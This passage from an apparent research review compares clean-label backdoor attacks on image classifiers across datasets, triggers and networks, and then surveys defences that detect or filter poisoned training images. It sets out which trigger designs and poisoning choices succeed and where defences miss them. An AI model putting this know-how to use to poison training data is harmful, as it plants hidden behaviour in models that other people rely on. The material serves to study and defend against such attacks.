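| Two large squares of matching colour (robust, hard to learn) | The network learns the trigger poorly | The network learns the trigger well |
| A faint regular pattern (non-robust, easy to learn) | The network learns the trigger well | The network learns the trigger poorly |

Both kinds of content would have to predict the class equally well and appear equally often. The researchers would also need to confirm that one kind is easier to learn by counting the updates a network needs to learn each without a trigger. The attack success rate alone would be misleading, because a trigger can override faint content more easily at test time. A better measure would be how much the trigger raises the target class's score, both on images with content and on blank ones. A version with photographs could compare robustified images with images containing mainly non-robust features, after matching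 them for learning speed.

None of the experiments above does this. Zhu and colleagues disturbed the content but added no trigger, and Weng and colleagues used adversarial training, which changed robustness and difficulty together. Wu, Chen and colleagues come closest, but they varied the robustness of the added cue and left the content unchanged.

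## How large the obstacle is across datasets, models and triggers

Reported success rates for the simplest clean-label attack vary widely. Huynh and colleagues write that a BadNets patch on correctly labelled images "completely fails", and in their CIFAR-10 test it succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues put a patch on randomly chosen images from the same dataset and measured success rates of 31% to 80%. Since the dataset is the same, some other difference between the experiments must determine whether the image content blocks the trigger.

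### The plain patch on CIFAR-10

The table also includes results from Wu and colleagues, who tried several patches under one training procedure. All three groups used aeroplanes as the target class and chose the poisoned images at random. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a dash marks a detail missing from the setup description.

| Source | Class poisoning rate | Patch | Augmentation | Network | Training | Attack success rate |
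|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues | 50% | Full contrast, design — | — | ResNet-18 variant | 200 epochs, learning rate cut in two steps | 5.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5%, 10%, 20% | Black and white | — | ResNet-18 | 300 epochs, learning rate lowered gradually | 31%, 45%, 78% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5%, 10%, 20% | Black and white | — | VGG-19 | 300 epochs, learning rate lowered gradually | 63%, 78%, 80% |
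| Wu and colleagues | 10%, 25% | Black and white | Crops and flips | ResNet-18 | 200 epochs | 42%, 78% |
| Wu and colleagues | 10%, 25% | All black | Crops and flips | ResNet-18 | 200 epochs | 12%, 34% |

The poisoning rate can't explain the conflict, because Huynh and colleagues poisoned the most images and had the least success. Augmentation probably can't explain it either, because the three groups that trained ResNet-18 networks probably all used it. Their networks classified about 94% to 95% of normal images correctly, while Turner and colleagues' network reached 87% without augmentation.

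Patch design is the only difference anyone has tested properly, and it has a large effect. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the black-and-white pattern with a plain black square cut the success rate from 42% to 12% at the lower poisoning rate and from 78% to 34% at the higher one. A white square did about as badly. Photographs contain many small dark or bright areas but few tiny blocks of alternating black and white, so these results fit the view that a trigger has to stand out from natural images.

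But even the black square reached a 34% success rate with 1,250 poisoned images, while Huynh and colleagues' patch reached 5.5% with 2,500. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. With 500 poisoned images, the black square succeeded 12% of the time in one of Wu and colleagues' experiments and 20% in another. In a third, which apparently used the same square, 1,500 images produced only 19%.

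The patch's position might also explain part of the gap. Turner and colleagues found that crops and flips made a single-corner patch useless, while Wu and colleagues used both and still reached 78%. A small crop can remove a patch at the edge of an image but leave one slightly further in intact. Nobody has compared positions in this setting, or trained one group's patch with another group's code.

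The groups may also count success differently. On German traffic signs, Nguyen and colleagues report success rates of 5.7%, 5.8% and 6.1% for the patch as the class poisoning rate rises from 5% to 20%. The success rate barely changes while the number of poisoned images quadruples, so it looks like a floor, a minimum rate that doesn't depend on the attack. There would be such a floor if the researchers included the test set's own images of the target class. On CIFAR-10 it would be about 10%, and correcting for it would lower the 45% in the table to about 39%. The correction is too small to explain the conflicting results, but it matters for low rates elsewhere.

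The shared choice of aeroplanes as the target class may make the patch look more effective than it is. When Turner and colleagues put their patch on a quarter of each class in turn, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class in ten. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues poisoned the most often forgotten fifth of a class, and the success rate ranged from 39% to 93% across nine target classes. "Completely fails" is therefore a fair description of one patch under one training procedure, but not of patches on correctly labelled images in general.

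### Smaller classes and other kinds of image

When a dataset has more classes, each class usually has fewer images, so the attacker soon runs out of images to poison. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images. When Wu and colleagues poisoned a random fifth of one class, the attack success rate was 7.5% for the patch and 40% for Blended. When they poisoned half, the rates were 51% and 66%.

Like CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet has 500 images per class, but its images are twice as wide and it has 200 classes. Poisoning half a class, again 250 images, gave attack success rates of only 17% for the patch and 28% for Blended. The researchers had enlarged the patch to nine by nine pixels, so it covered 2% of the image, compared with 0.9% on CIFAR-100.

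This drop is hard to explain with a simple version of the competition account. Tiny-ImageNet is harder to classify (57% accuracy on normal images, against 78% on CIFAR-100), so its content should compete less with the trigger. But accuracy on test images may be the wrong measure. Updates shrink as the network fits its training images, and a network trained for 400 epochs can fit nearly all of them and still misclassify many new ones. Wu and colleagues don't report how well their networks fit the training images, so this explanation remains a guess.

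Traffic signs are at the other extreme, with 99% accuracy, and the patch had no clear effect there. But at the same 10% class poisoning rate, Blended succeeded on 42% of images and the sine-wave trigger SIG on 48%, so images that are easy to classify evidently don't block every trigger.

Another result from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the number of poisoned images matters as well as the share. They put SIG on 10% of four traffic-sign classes of different sizes:

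| Images in the class | Images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48% |
| 900 | 90 | 44% |
| 300 | 30 | 2% |
| 150 | 15 | 16% |

Attack success was much higher for the two large classes than for the two small ones. It was also higher for the smallest class than for the next smallest, so differences between the signs must also matter. Photographs of public figures showed a similar pattern. SIG reached 29% success with half of one person's 322 images poisoned, or about 161 photographs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 50% with only 5% of the class poisoned, but that was 250 images.

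### ImageNet and networks that already know it

Zhu and colleagues report the weakest results for clean-label attacks. They poisoned 80% of the target class and compared four earlier kinds of attack. Two of these, WaNet and ISSBA, use triggers that vary from image to image. Turner and colleagues' method perturbs the images and, in this version, adds a small square in each corner. The universal trigger is a single faint pattern, optimised to push any image towards the target class.

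| Attack, with correct labels | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2.2% | 1.0% | 14% | 10% |
| ISSBA | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Turner and colleagues' method | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Optimised universal trigger | 16% | 19% | 46% | 56% |

The target class makes up 1% of the ImageNet test images and 5% of the faces. If the counts include those images, neither ISSBA nor the method of Turner and colleagues had any effect on either dataset. The universal trigger did much better, but the table doesn't show how many images with that trigger a network without a backdoor would assign to the target class.

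Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection could favour image content by keeping the updates small from the first poisoned image. The face networks had no such pretraining. In the toy classifier, an image with a content score of +4 changes the trigger weight only about a twenty-eighth as much as an image with a score of 0, roughly the score an untrained classifier would give. Pretrained filters also already respond to objects and textures, whereas a new trigger may need new filters. Zhu and colleagues trained for only 30 epochs at a low learning rate, which left little time for new filters to form.

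However, pretraining doesn't protect a network against every trigger. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of three ImageNet-pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with the checkerboard added to 520 images. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on ResNet-50, 85% on ConvNeXt-S and 79% on Swin-T, compared with 84% on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same data. The pretrained networks had learned the image content as well as Zhu and colleagues' networks had, but they trained for 100 epochs on a more distinctive trigger.

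Attacks can also fail without pretraining. Turner and colleagues' method and the sine wave each succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the same 100 classes, with the same number of poisoned images and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Both could change each pixel value by at most 16, which makes a patch much fainter than usual. The low ImageNet rates in the table may therefore be due as much to the triggers as to pretraining.

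Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, conclude that earlier clean-label attacks may fail on high-resolution images. They tested Turner and colleagues' method on ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes with about 1,000 training photographs each, and poisoned 5% of the dataset, or about half of the target class. The attack succeeded only 15% of the time, even though the perturbation fooled a clean network on 96% of the images and the trigger was a square of 50 by 50 pixels.

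Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. The victim was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and it trained on the poisoned data for a single epoch in batches of 100, or roughly 100 updates. In CIFAR-10 attacks, the victim usually trains for 100 epochs or more. In the same test, random noise over the whole picture reached 41%, so even this brief training could partly establish a trigger, though the noise was strong enough (up to 40 per pixel value) to hide some of the test images' content.

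Luo and colleagues' own triggers reached 95% and 99%, but these figures don't measure how well the network learned a trigger in one epoch. The researchers had trained the trigger generator to push images of other classes towards the target class in a clean network, and they say such triggers have some success before any poisoning.

### The checkerboard beyond CIFAR-10

The obstacle is easier to compare between datasets in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who used one pattern and nearly the same training procedure on four datasets. CelebA-8 contains celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by whether they show make-up, an open mouth and a smile. ImageNet-100 is the same set of 100 ImageNet classes used above.

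The 0.4% poisoning rate for ImageNet-100 is a share of the whole dataset, equal to 40% of the target class, whereas the 0.4% rate for CIFAR-10 is a share of the target class only.

| Dataset | Width in pixels | Images poisoned | Class poisoning rate | Largest change per pixel value | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 | 64 | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 96% |
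| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 50 | 10% | 10 | 96% |
| ImageNet-100 | 224 | 520 | 40% | 16 | 84% |

The class poisoning rates differ by a factor of about 1,000, though the number of poisoned images differs by a factor of only 26. ImageNet-100 needed the most images and the strongest trigger, but had the lowest success rate. Using 460 poisoned images instead of 520 reduced that rate from 84% to 59%, and keeping 520 images but lowering the limit on trigger strength from 16 to 12 reduced it to 50%. The network trained at 12 reached 89% when tested with a trigger strength of 24, so it had learned the fainter pattern reasonably well, and much of the difficulty lay in overriding the content of the test images.

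The faces were the easiest to attack even though they are twice as wide as CIFAR-10 pictures, so resolution alone doesn't explain this order. Yang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard stands out more on aligned faces because their backgrounds are smoother, and they attribute the difficulty of ImageNet-100 to its size and richer textures. This fits the separability score, which measures how much a pattern differs from natural variation.

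Augmentation is another possible cause. Training on large photographs often involves cropping and rescaling them, and rescaling blurs a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Yang and colleagues added the trigger before augmentation, so any rescaling would have weakened it in training.

Huynh and colleagues' optimised triggers were also less effective on larger photographs. With about half of the target class poisoned and the same limit of 10, the reported success rate was 84% on ten ImageNet classes and 98% on CIFAR-10. But half of an ImageNet class is only about 650 images, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10, so the photographs and the number of poisoned images again changed together.

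### Network architecture and surrogate mismatch

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Transformers divide an image into pieces and learn how the pieces relate, and they usually need more training data. With 20 checkerboard-poisoned images in CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 89% to 99% on four convolutional networks. Two transformers trained from scratch, CCT and ViT-Small, reached 50% and 36%. With 100 poisoned images, they reached 76% and 54%.

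The transformers were also worse at recognising normal images, with 88% and 84% accuracy, against 93% to 96% for the convolutional networks. They were not easier to attack, which suggests that weak knowledge of the content is not enough to help a trigger. Yang and colleagues propose that a network trained on too little data learns both the content and the trigger less well. The 79% success rate on Swin-T, a pretrained transformer, supports this explanation because it was close to the rates on the two pretrained convolutional networks.

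A black-and-white patch behaved differently. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 500 random CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 11% of test images with a ViT and 45% with a ResNet-18. The ViT classified 98.8% of normal images correctly, so it had almost certainly been pretrained on a larger dataset. Its 11% may come entirely from test images that already belonged to the target class. The ViT therefore hardly learned the trigger, as the competition account predicts for a network that already classifies the content very well, but the two networks differed in both architecture and amount of pretraining, so either could explain the gap.

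Some attacks also depend on how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles the victim's. Zhu and colleagues computed Turner and colleagues' perturbations for CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 and poisoned 80% of the class. The attack succeeded 87% of the time when the victim model was also a VGG-16, and 66% when it was a ResNet-18. They attribute the drop to perturbations that are specific to one model. If they are right, the perturbation obscures the image content less for the victim than for the surrogate, and the victim can still use what remains.

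But the ResNet-18 may have been harder to attack even without a mismatch between surrogate and victim. Nguyen and colleagues' plain patch, which needed no surrogate, succeeded on 78% of images with VGG-19 and 45% with ResNet-18 when they poisoned 10% of the class. Blended and SIG succeeded more often with ResNet-18, so neither architecture is more vulnerable in general. To measure the effect of the mismatch, Zhu and colleagues would also have needed to compute perturbations on a ResNet-18 and use them to attack both victims.

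### What a correct label costs the attacker

Comparing clean-label attacks with attacks that use false labels helps separate the effect of image content from the difficulty of learning the trigger under any label. Wu and colleagues report both kinds of attack on CIFAR-100, though as separate experiments. The attacker chose images at random in both.

| Labels | Images poisoned | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
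| False | 25 | 69% | 73% |
| False | 50 | 81% | 82% |
| Correct | 100 | 7.5% | 40% |
| Correct | 250 | 51% | 66% |

For both triggers, 250 correctly labelled images were less effective than 25 falsely labelled ones. An attacker using correct labels would therefore need more than ten times as many poisoned images to do equally well, in line with Barni and colleagues' estimate of about ten times. This factor includes any effect of missing practice.

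Needing ten times as many poisoned images does little to protect a class with thousands of images, but it can stop an attack on a class with a few hundred, because the attacker runs out of images to poison. This may be why the obstacle looks much larger on datasets with many small classes. It also seems large when the trigger is faint or varies between images, when the photographs are large and richly textured, and when a pretrained network trains only briefly on the poisoned data. The evidence is strongest for trigger design, because researchers have varied it while holding the rest of the experiment fixed.

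The effects of resolution and pretraining are much less certain. No experiment here shrinks the same photographs to several sizes while keeping the number of poisoned images constant, or trains one architecture both from scratch and from pretrained weights on the same poisoned data. Those tests would measure only the attack's success, so each would have to be repeated with false labels to show whether the image content had become a larger obstacle or the trigger had become harder to see.

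## What the competition between features means for defence

How attackers handle image content suggests where defenders might look for poisoned images. The competition between features also helps explain why detectors that catch mislabelled poisoned images often miss correctly labelled ones.

### Where to look for poisoned images

If a trigger is easiest to learn on images whose content supports their label poorly, a defender could inspect the hardest or most unusual members of each class first, using the same ranking that Nguyen and colleagues used to choose which images to poison. There seems to be no published test of such an audit, and its value would vary greatly with the attack. On CIFAR-10, the hardest tenth of every class comes to 5,000 images. These would include all 500 poisoned images if the attacker had used the same ranking, but only about two of the 20 randomly chosen images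 that carried the checkerboard.

The ranking of images by loss also depends on which model the auditor uses. In Turner and colleagues' successful attacks, the poisoned images had a low loss as long as the trigger was present, so a model trained on the poisoned data would rank them as easy. A model trained without the trigger would rank them as hard based on their content, but it would rank many clean images as just as hard. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports that hard clean images and poisoned images have similar losses. It separates them by training the model normally for one epoch, which lowers the loss on poisoned images much faster. Auditors may therefore do best to inspect images that are hard for a clean model but suddenly become easy when it is trained on the poisoned data, though this too is an inference.

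Even with a short list, people are poor at spotting poisoned images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators examined images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels.

Another idea is to help the network learn image content sooner or better, but the evidence for it is weak. Augmentation and adversarial training both change how a network learns content, yet both made some triggers more effective. The closest to a direct test is DBD, a defence that first learns features from the images without using their labels. It reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack to 1.5% on CIFAR-10. But Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that Freq, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern, still succeeded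 more than 89% of the time against DBD. With few poisoned images, Freq had reached only 70% without any defence. Evidently, a network can still learn the trigger as a feature when it learns without labels.

A defender who thinks a model learns the trigger because it stands out would look for a cue shared by images that otherwise differ. Averaging the poisoned images can reveal such a cue, but the main difficulty is finding those images. Suppose 20 of a class's 5,000 images carry a pattern that changes each pixel value by 10, and a pixel varies between images with a standard deviation of 60. The pattern shifts the class average by 0.04, far less than the sampling error of about 0.85. Averaged over the 20 poisoned images alone, it shifts each pixel by the full 10 against an error of about 13, and a regular pattern across thousands of pixels would be clearly visible.

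For meaningful triggers such as a hairstyle, the defender could add correctly labelled images from other classes that have the same attribute. In the toy classifier, a few of these exceptions stopped the trigger weight from growing. Guo, Pintor and colleagues provide some support from a real network, although they were not testing a defence. When images from other classes also carried the Freq trigger with their correct labels, its success rate fell from 99% to 2%, or from 69% to 2% with fewer poisoned images. A defender can do this only for triggers they can guess, and nobody seems to have tried it as a defence against attribute triggers.

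### How class features mislead a detector

Correct labels remove the most obvious evidence of an attack. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that clean-label poisoning defeats simple label checks and basic filters that look for statistical outliers among a class's features. The poisoned images' features are close to those of legitimate images because most of their content is legitimate.

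Natural features can also interfere with backdoor detection after training. Some detectors examine only the finished model. For each class, they search for an input, or a change to an input, that produces that class most strongly, and they raise an alarm if the result for one class differs greatly from the others. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that a class with very distinctive content can look backdoored when it is not, and that the target class may not stand out if the trigger is weak compared with the class's natural content.

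Made-up numbers illustrate both problems. Suppose the detector measures how far a class's score can exceed the next highest, and natural content alone allows margins of 10 for trucks, 6 for ships and 5 for birds. A trigger adds 3 to the margin for birds, raising it to 8, but trucks still look the most suspicious. If the detector could ignore each class's natural content, the margins would be 0 for trucks, 0 for ships and 3 for birds.

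### Class subspace orthogonalization

Yang, Miller and Kesidis try to achieve that subtraction, first in a linear classifier. There the weights $w_k$ for an ordinary class $k$ are a weighted sum of its training images, while the weights for the target class $t$ also include a poisoned image $b$, multiplied by some $\alpha > 0$. The detector then searches only among inputs $y$ that are perpendicular to every clean image of the class:

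$$\max_{\lVert y\rVert = 1,\; y \perp \text{clean images of } k} w_k^\top y \;=\; \begin{cases} 0 & k \neq t \\ \lVert b_\perp \rVert & k = t \end{cases}$$

Here $b_\perp$ is the part of $\alpha b$ that no combination of the clean images can reproduce. The derivation assumes that $b$ came from another class, but it also works for a bird with a trigger if the trigger has such a part. In raw pixels the trigger may not have one, because a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images with only 3,072 colour values each, so combinations of them could probably reproduce any pattern.

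For deep networks, the method works on features from the last convolutional layer and replaces the strict condition with a penalty. From ten clean images per class, it learns a mask that picks out the features the network needs to recognise the class. One version builds on an existing detector called MMBD, which searches for the input $z$ with the largest margin. With $g_k$ for the score of class $k$, the search now minimises

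$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

where $C_t(z)$ is the average similarity between the features of $z$ and the masked features of the clean images, with negative similarities counted as zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids natural content.

The table gives results for clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Each figure covers ten models, each tested five times, and a detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

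| Models tested | MMBD | MMBD with class features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack, 5% of dataset | 30% | 76% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack, 10% of dataset | 78% | 100% |
| *Narcissus* | 16% | 56% |
| Refool (a trigger like a reflection in glass) | 76% | 94% |
| Sine wave (SIG) | 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor (correctly passed) | 86% | 96% |

Detection improved while false alarms fell from 14% to 4%, so the gain did not come from lowering the threshold for an alarm. This is good evidence that natural features were interfering with detection. Other detectors gained little or nothing on Turner and colleagues' attack. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a small trigger, went from 0% to 4%, and PT-RED, which looks for a small additive change, stayed at 10%. Removing the class features helps only if the detector's search can find the trigger.

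The remaining misses on *Narcissus* would make sense if its trigger resembles the features of the target class, because the penalty would then suppress part of the trigger too. Yang, Miller and Kesidis did not measure this resemblance for *Narcissus*, but they found that it was low for Turner and colleagues' attack. In the last layer, clean images of the target class had an average similarity of 0.77 to one another. Images from other classes had a similarity to them of 0.29 without the trigger and 0.22 with it. The trigger therefore produced the target label without making the images' features more like those of the target class, as the method requires.

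### Catching a trigger that the network learns early

A defender who controls training can watch a network learn the trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on nine kinds of poisoned data and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, the loss was near zero after two epochs, as it was for most of the false-label attacks. The loss took longer to fall for the sine wave and a feature-matching attack, which also keep the labels correct.

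Their defence uses this head start. For the first 20 epochs, whenever the loss on an image drops below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for the labelled class), training raises it again. Clean images stay near that level, while images with an easily learned trigger fall below it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy. The last 20 epochs lower the loss on the other images while raising it on those set aside. For the BadNets patch, every image set aside was poisoned, compared with only 26% when the loss was not pushed back up to 0.5.

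The toy classifier suggests why that step matters, and why correct labels may weaken the signal. Suppose the trigger has so far added 2 to an image's score. While the content score is still 0, the trigger lowers the loss by 0.57. Once the network recognises the content and the content score is +4, the same trigger lowers the loss by only 0.016, because the loss on a correctly labelled image is already close to zero. Holding the losses near 0.5 keeps the difference at about 0.42.

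The defence nevertheless worked very well against clean-label attacks. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the sine-wave attack from 62% to 0.01% and that of Turner and colleagues' attack from 54% to 0%. Accuracy rose from about 84% to 89% in both cases. At a stated poisoning rate of 10%, success fell from over 99% to below 0.1% for both attacks. It is unclear how many images were poisoned at that rate, because 10% of the dataset is the whole target class in CIFAR-10 and more than an average class in the two other datasets used to test the sine wave.

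Augmentation alone may also account for some of the rise in accuracy and fall in attack success after the defence. Li, Koren and colleagues used augmentation in the middle stage of the defence, but trained the undefended models without it because it hinders backdoors.

Other groups found the early signal less dependable. Guo, Pintor and colleagues tested how well the defence finds Freq images when it sets aside the 5% of the data with the lowest loss. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it found 93% of the poisoned images. With 0.3% poisoned, or 150 images, it found 1%, which is worse than picking at random, although the attack still succeeded 70% of the time without a defence. Detection of a patch with false labels fell similarly, from 95% to 2%, so the small number of poisoned images, not the correct labels, probably caused the drop. The researchers describe ten epochs of training before the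 split and do not mention holding the loss near 0.5, which could explain part of the conflict with the original results.

### Filtering by resistance to perturbation

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, likewise saw the gap in loss disappear for a BadNets patch when they lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%. Their defence instead checks whether a small adversarial perturbation changes the network's prediction. After a short ordinary training run, they perturb every training image, changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. This changes the prediction for most clean photographs, but usually not for images with a high-contrast patch, because the patch keeps the prediction the same. They discard the images whose predictions don't change and train a new network adversarially on the rest.

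They tested only one clean-label attack, that of Turner and colleagues, with half of the target class in CIFAR-10 poisoned. The filter removed essentially all of the 2,500 poisoned images and about 5,100 clean ones.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on all images | 84.7% | 99.97% |
| Ordinary training after the filter | 93.7% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training after the filter | 84.0% | 0.6% |

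Zhao and Wressnegger give no figure for ordinary training without a defence. The middle row shows that the filter provided all the protection against the backdoor here, while adversarial training lowered accuracy by ten points and added resistance to adversarial examples. Adversarial training contributed more to the backdoor defence on traffic signs, where the attack success rate was 13% with the filter alone and 0.8% with the full method, while accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.0%.

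Faint triggers mostly pass the filter, and the method then depends on adversarial training to disrupt them. This worked well against three faint triggers, but the poisoned images were all mislabelled, so the result may not carry over to correctly labelled ones. The later defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) returns to ease of learning. It trains a reference model on the poisoned images instead of the clean ones, on the grounds that a backdoor is much easier to learn than a clean classifier.

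### Comparing images with a few verified ones

Prototype-guided robust learning, the method of Guo, Pintor and colleagues, starts with ten verified clean images per class. It averages their features into a prototype for each class and trains only on images whose nearest prototype matches their label. It also measures each image's distance from the verified images of its class and gives distant images a negative weight so that the network unlearns them.

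When they tested the parts separately, the label check found none of the Freq images, because a bird image with the trigger added still matches its label, "bird". The distance measure found 91% of them at the higher poisoning rate and 97% at the lower one.

| Clean-label attack | Share of target class | Accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Accuracy, defended | Attack success, defended |
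|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | 50% | 92% | 99% | over 91% | under 2% |
| Freq | 3% | 92% | 70% | over 91% | under 2% |
| *COMBAT* | 50% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 0% |

The *COMBAT* result is less impressive than it looks. Guo, Pintor and colleagues could not get the attack to work at its published strength, so they made the trigger much stronger, which may also have made the poisoned images easier to separate from clean ones. The method wrongly flags only about 3% of clean images, but at the lower poisoning rate that means some 1,500 clean images alongside 140 poisoned ones. A training procedure can tolerate this, but an auditor checking the flagged images would find that most are clean.

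*SAGE* compares every training image with a reference set of 20 verified clean images and two verified poisoned ones, using a feature extractor trained on other data. It removes the images that look more like the poisoned pair. Han and colleagues tested it on *Narcissus* and on three triggers placed on hard samples using Nguyen and colleagues' method, poisoning 10% of a CIFAR-10 class each time. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

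| Defence | *Narcissus* | Patch, hard samples | Blended, hard samples | Sine wave, hard samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 91% | 95%, 90% | 95%, 94% | 95%, 94% |
| *SAGE* | 93%, 13% | 95%, 27% | 95%, 46% | 94%, 34% |
| Activation clustering | 90%, 4% | 95%, 89% | 94%, 94% | 94%, 94% |
| Confusion training | 91%, 10% | 95%, 81% | 94%, 57% | 95%, 76% |
| FLARE | 54%, 5% | 55%, 7% | 46%, 10% | 49%, 7% |

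Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by the network's internal responses and discards the smaller one. FLARE does something similar across all layers, but discards so much data that the model becomes nearly useless. Confusion training reverses the competition between features by adding clean images with random labels. The network can then no longer fit image content, so the images it still fits probably contain a trigger.

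Activation clustering and confusion training did well against *Narcissus* but badly against a plain patch on hard samples. This may be because hard samples differ from one another as well as from their class, so they don't cluster tightly even when they share a trigger. If so, the two verified poisoned images that *SAGE* starts from would also represent the others less well, which fits its weaker results in the last three columns. An audit of hard samples would be most useful against these attacks, and finding even two poisoned images would be enough to start a method like *SAGE*.

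### When the trigger is easier to learn

Defenders cannot rely on training a network to recognise image content better to stop it from learning a distinctive trigger. Even pretrained networks that could already recognise their classes learned Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger.

Most of the training-time defences above depend on the network learning the trigger strongly despite competition from robust image features. They find poisoned images because the network has learned the trigger quickly, keeps responding to it under perturbation, or represents those images differently from the rest of their class. They are therefore suited to strong triggers, but can miss those the network learns slowly yet well enough to be dangerous, as with Freq on 150 images.

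Cleaning the training data also cannot remove a response that a clean model already has. Guo, Pintor and colleagues left *Narcissus* out of their tests for this reason, arguing that it relies on a perturbation that transfers between models. The same problem can arise without an attacker. The sunglasses in Dao and colleagues' photographs sometimes misled even a model trained on clean data.
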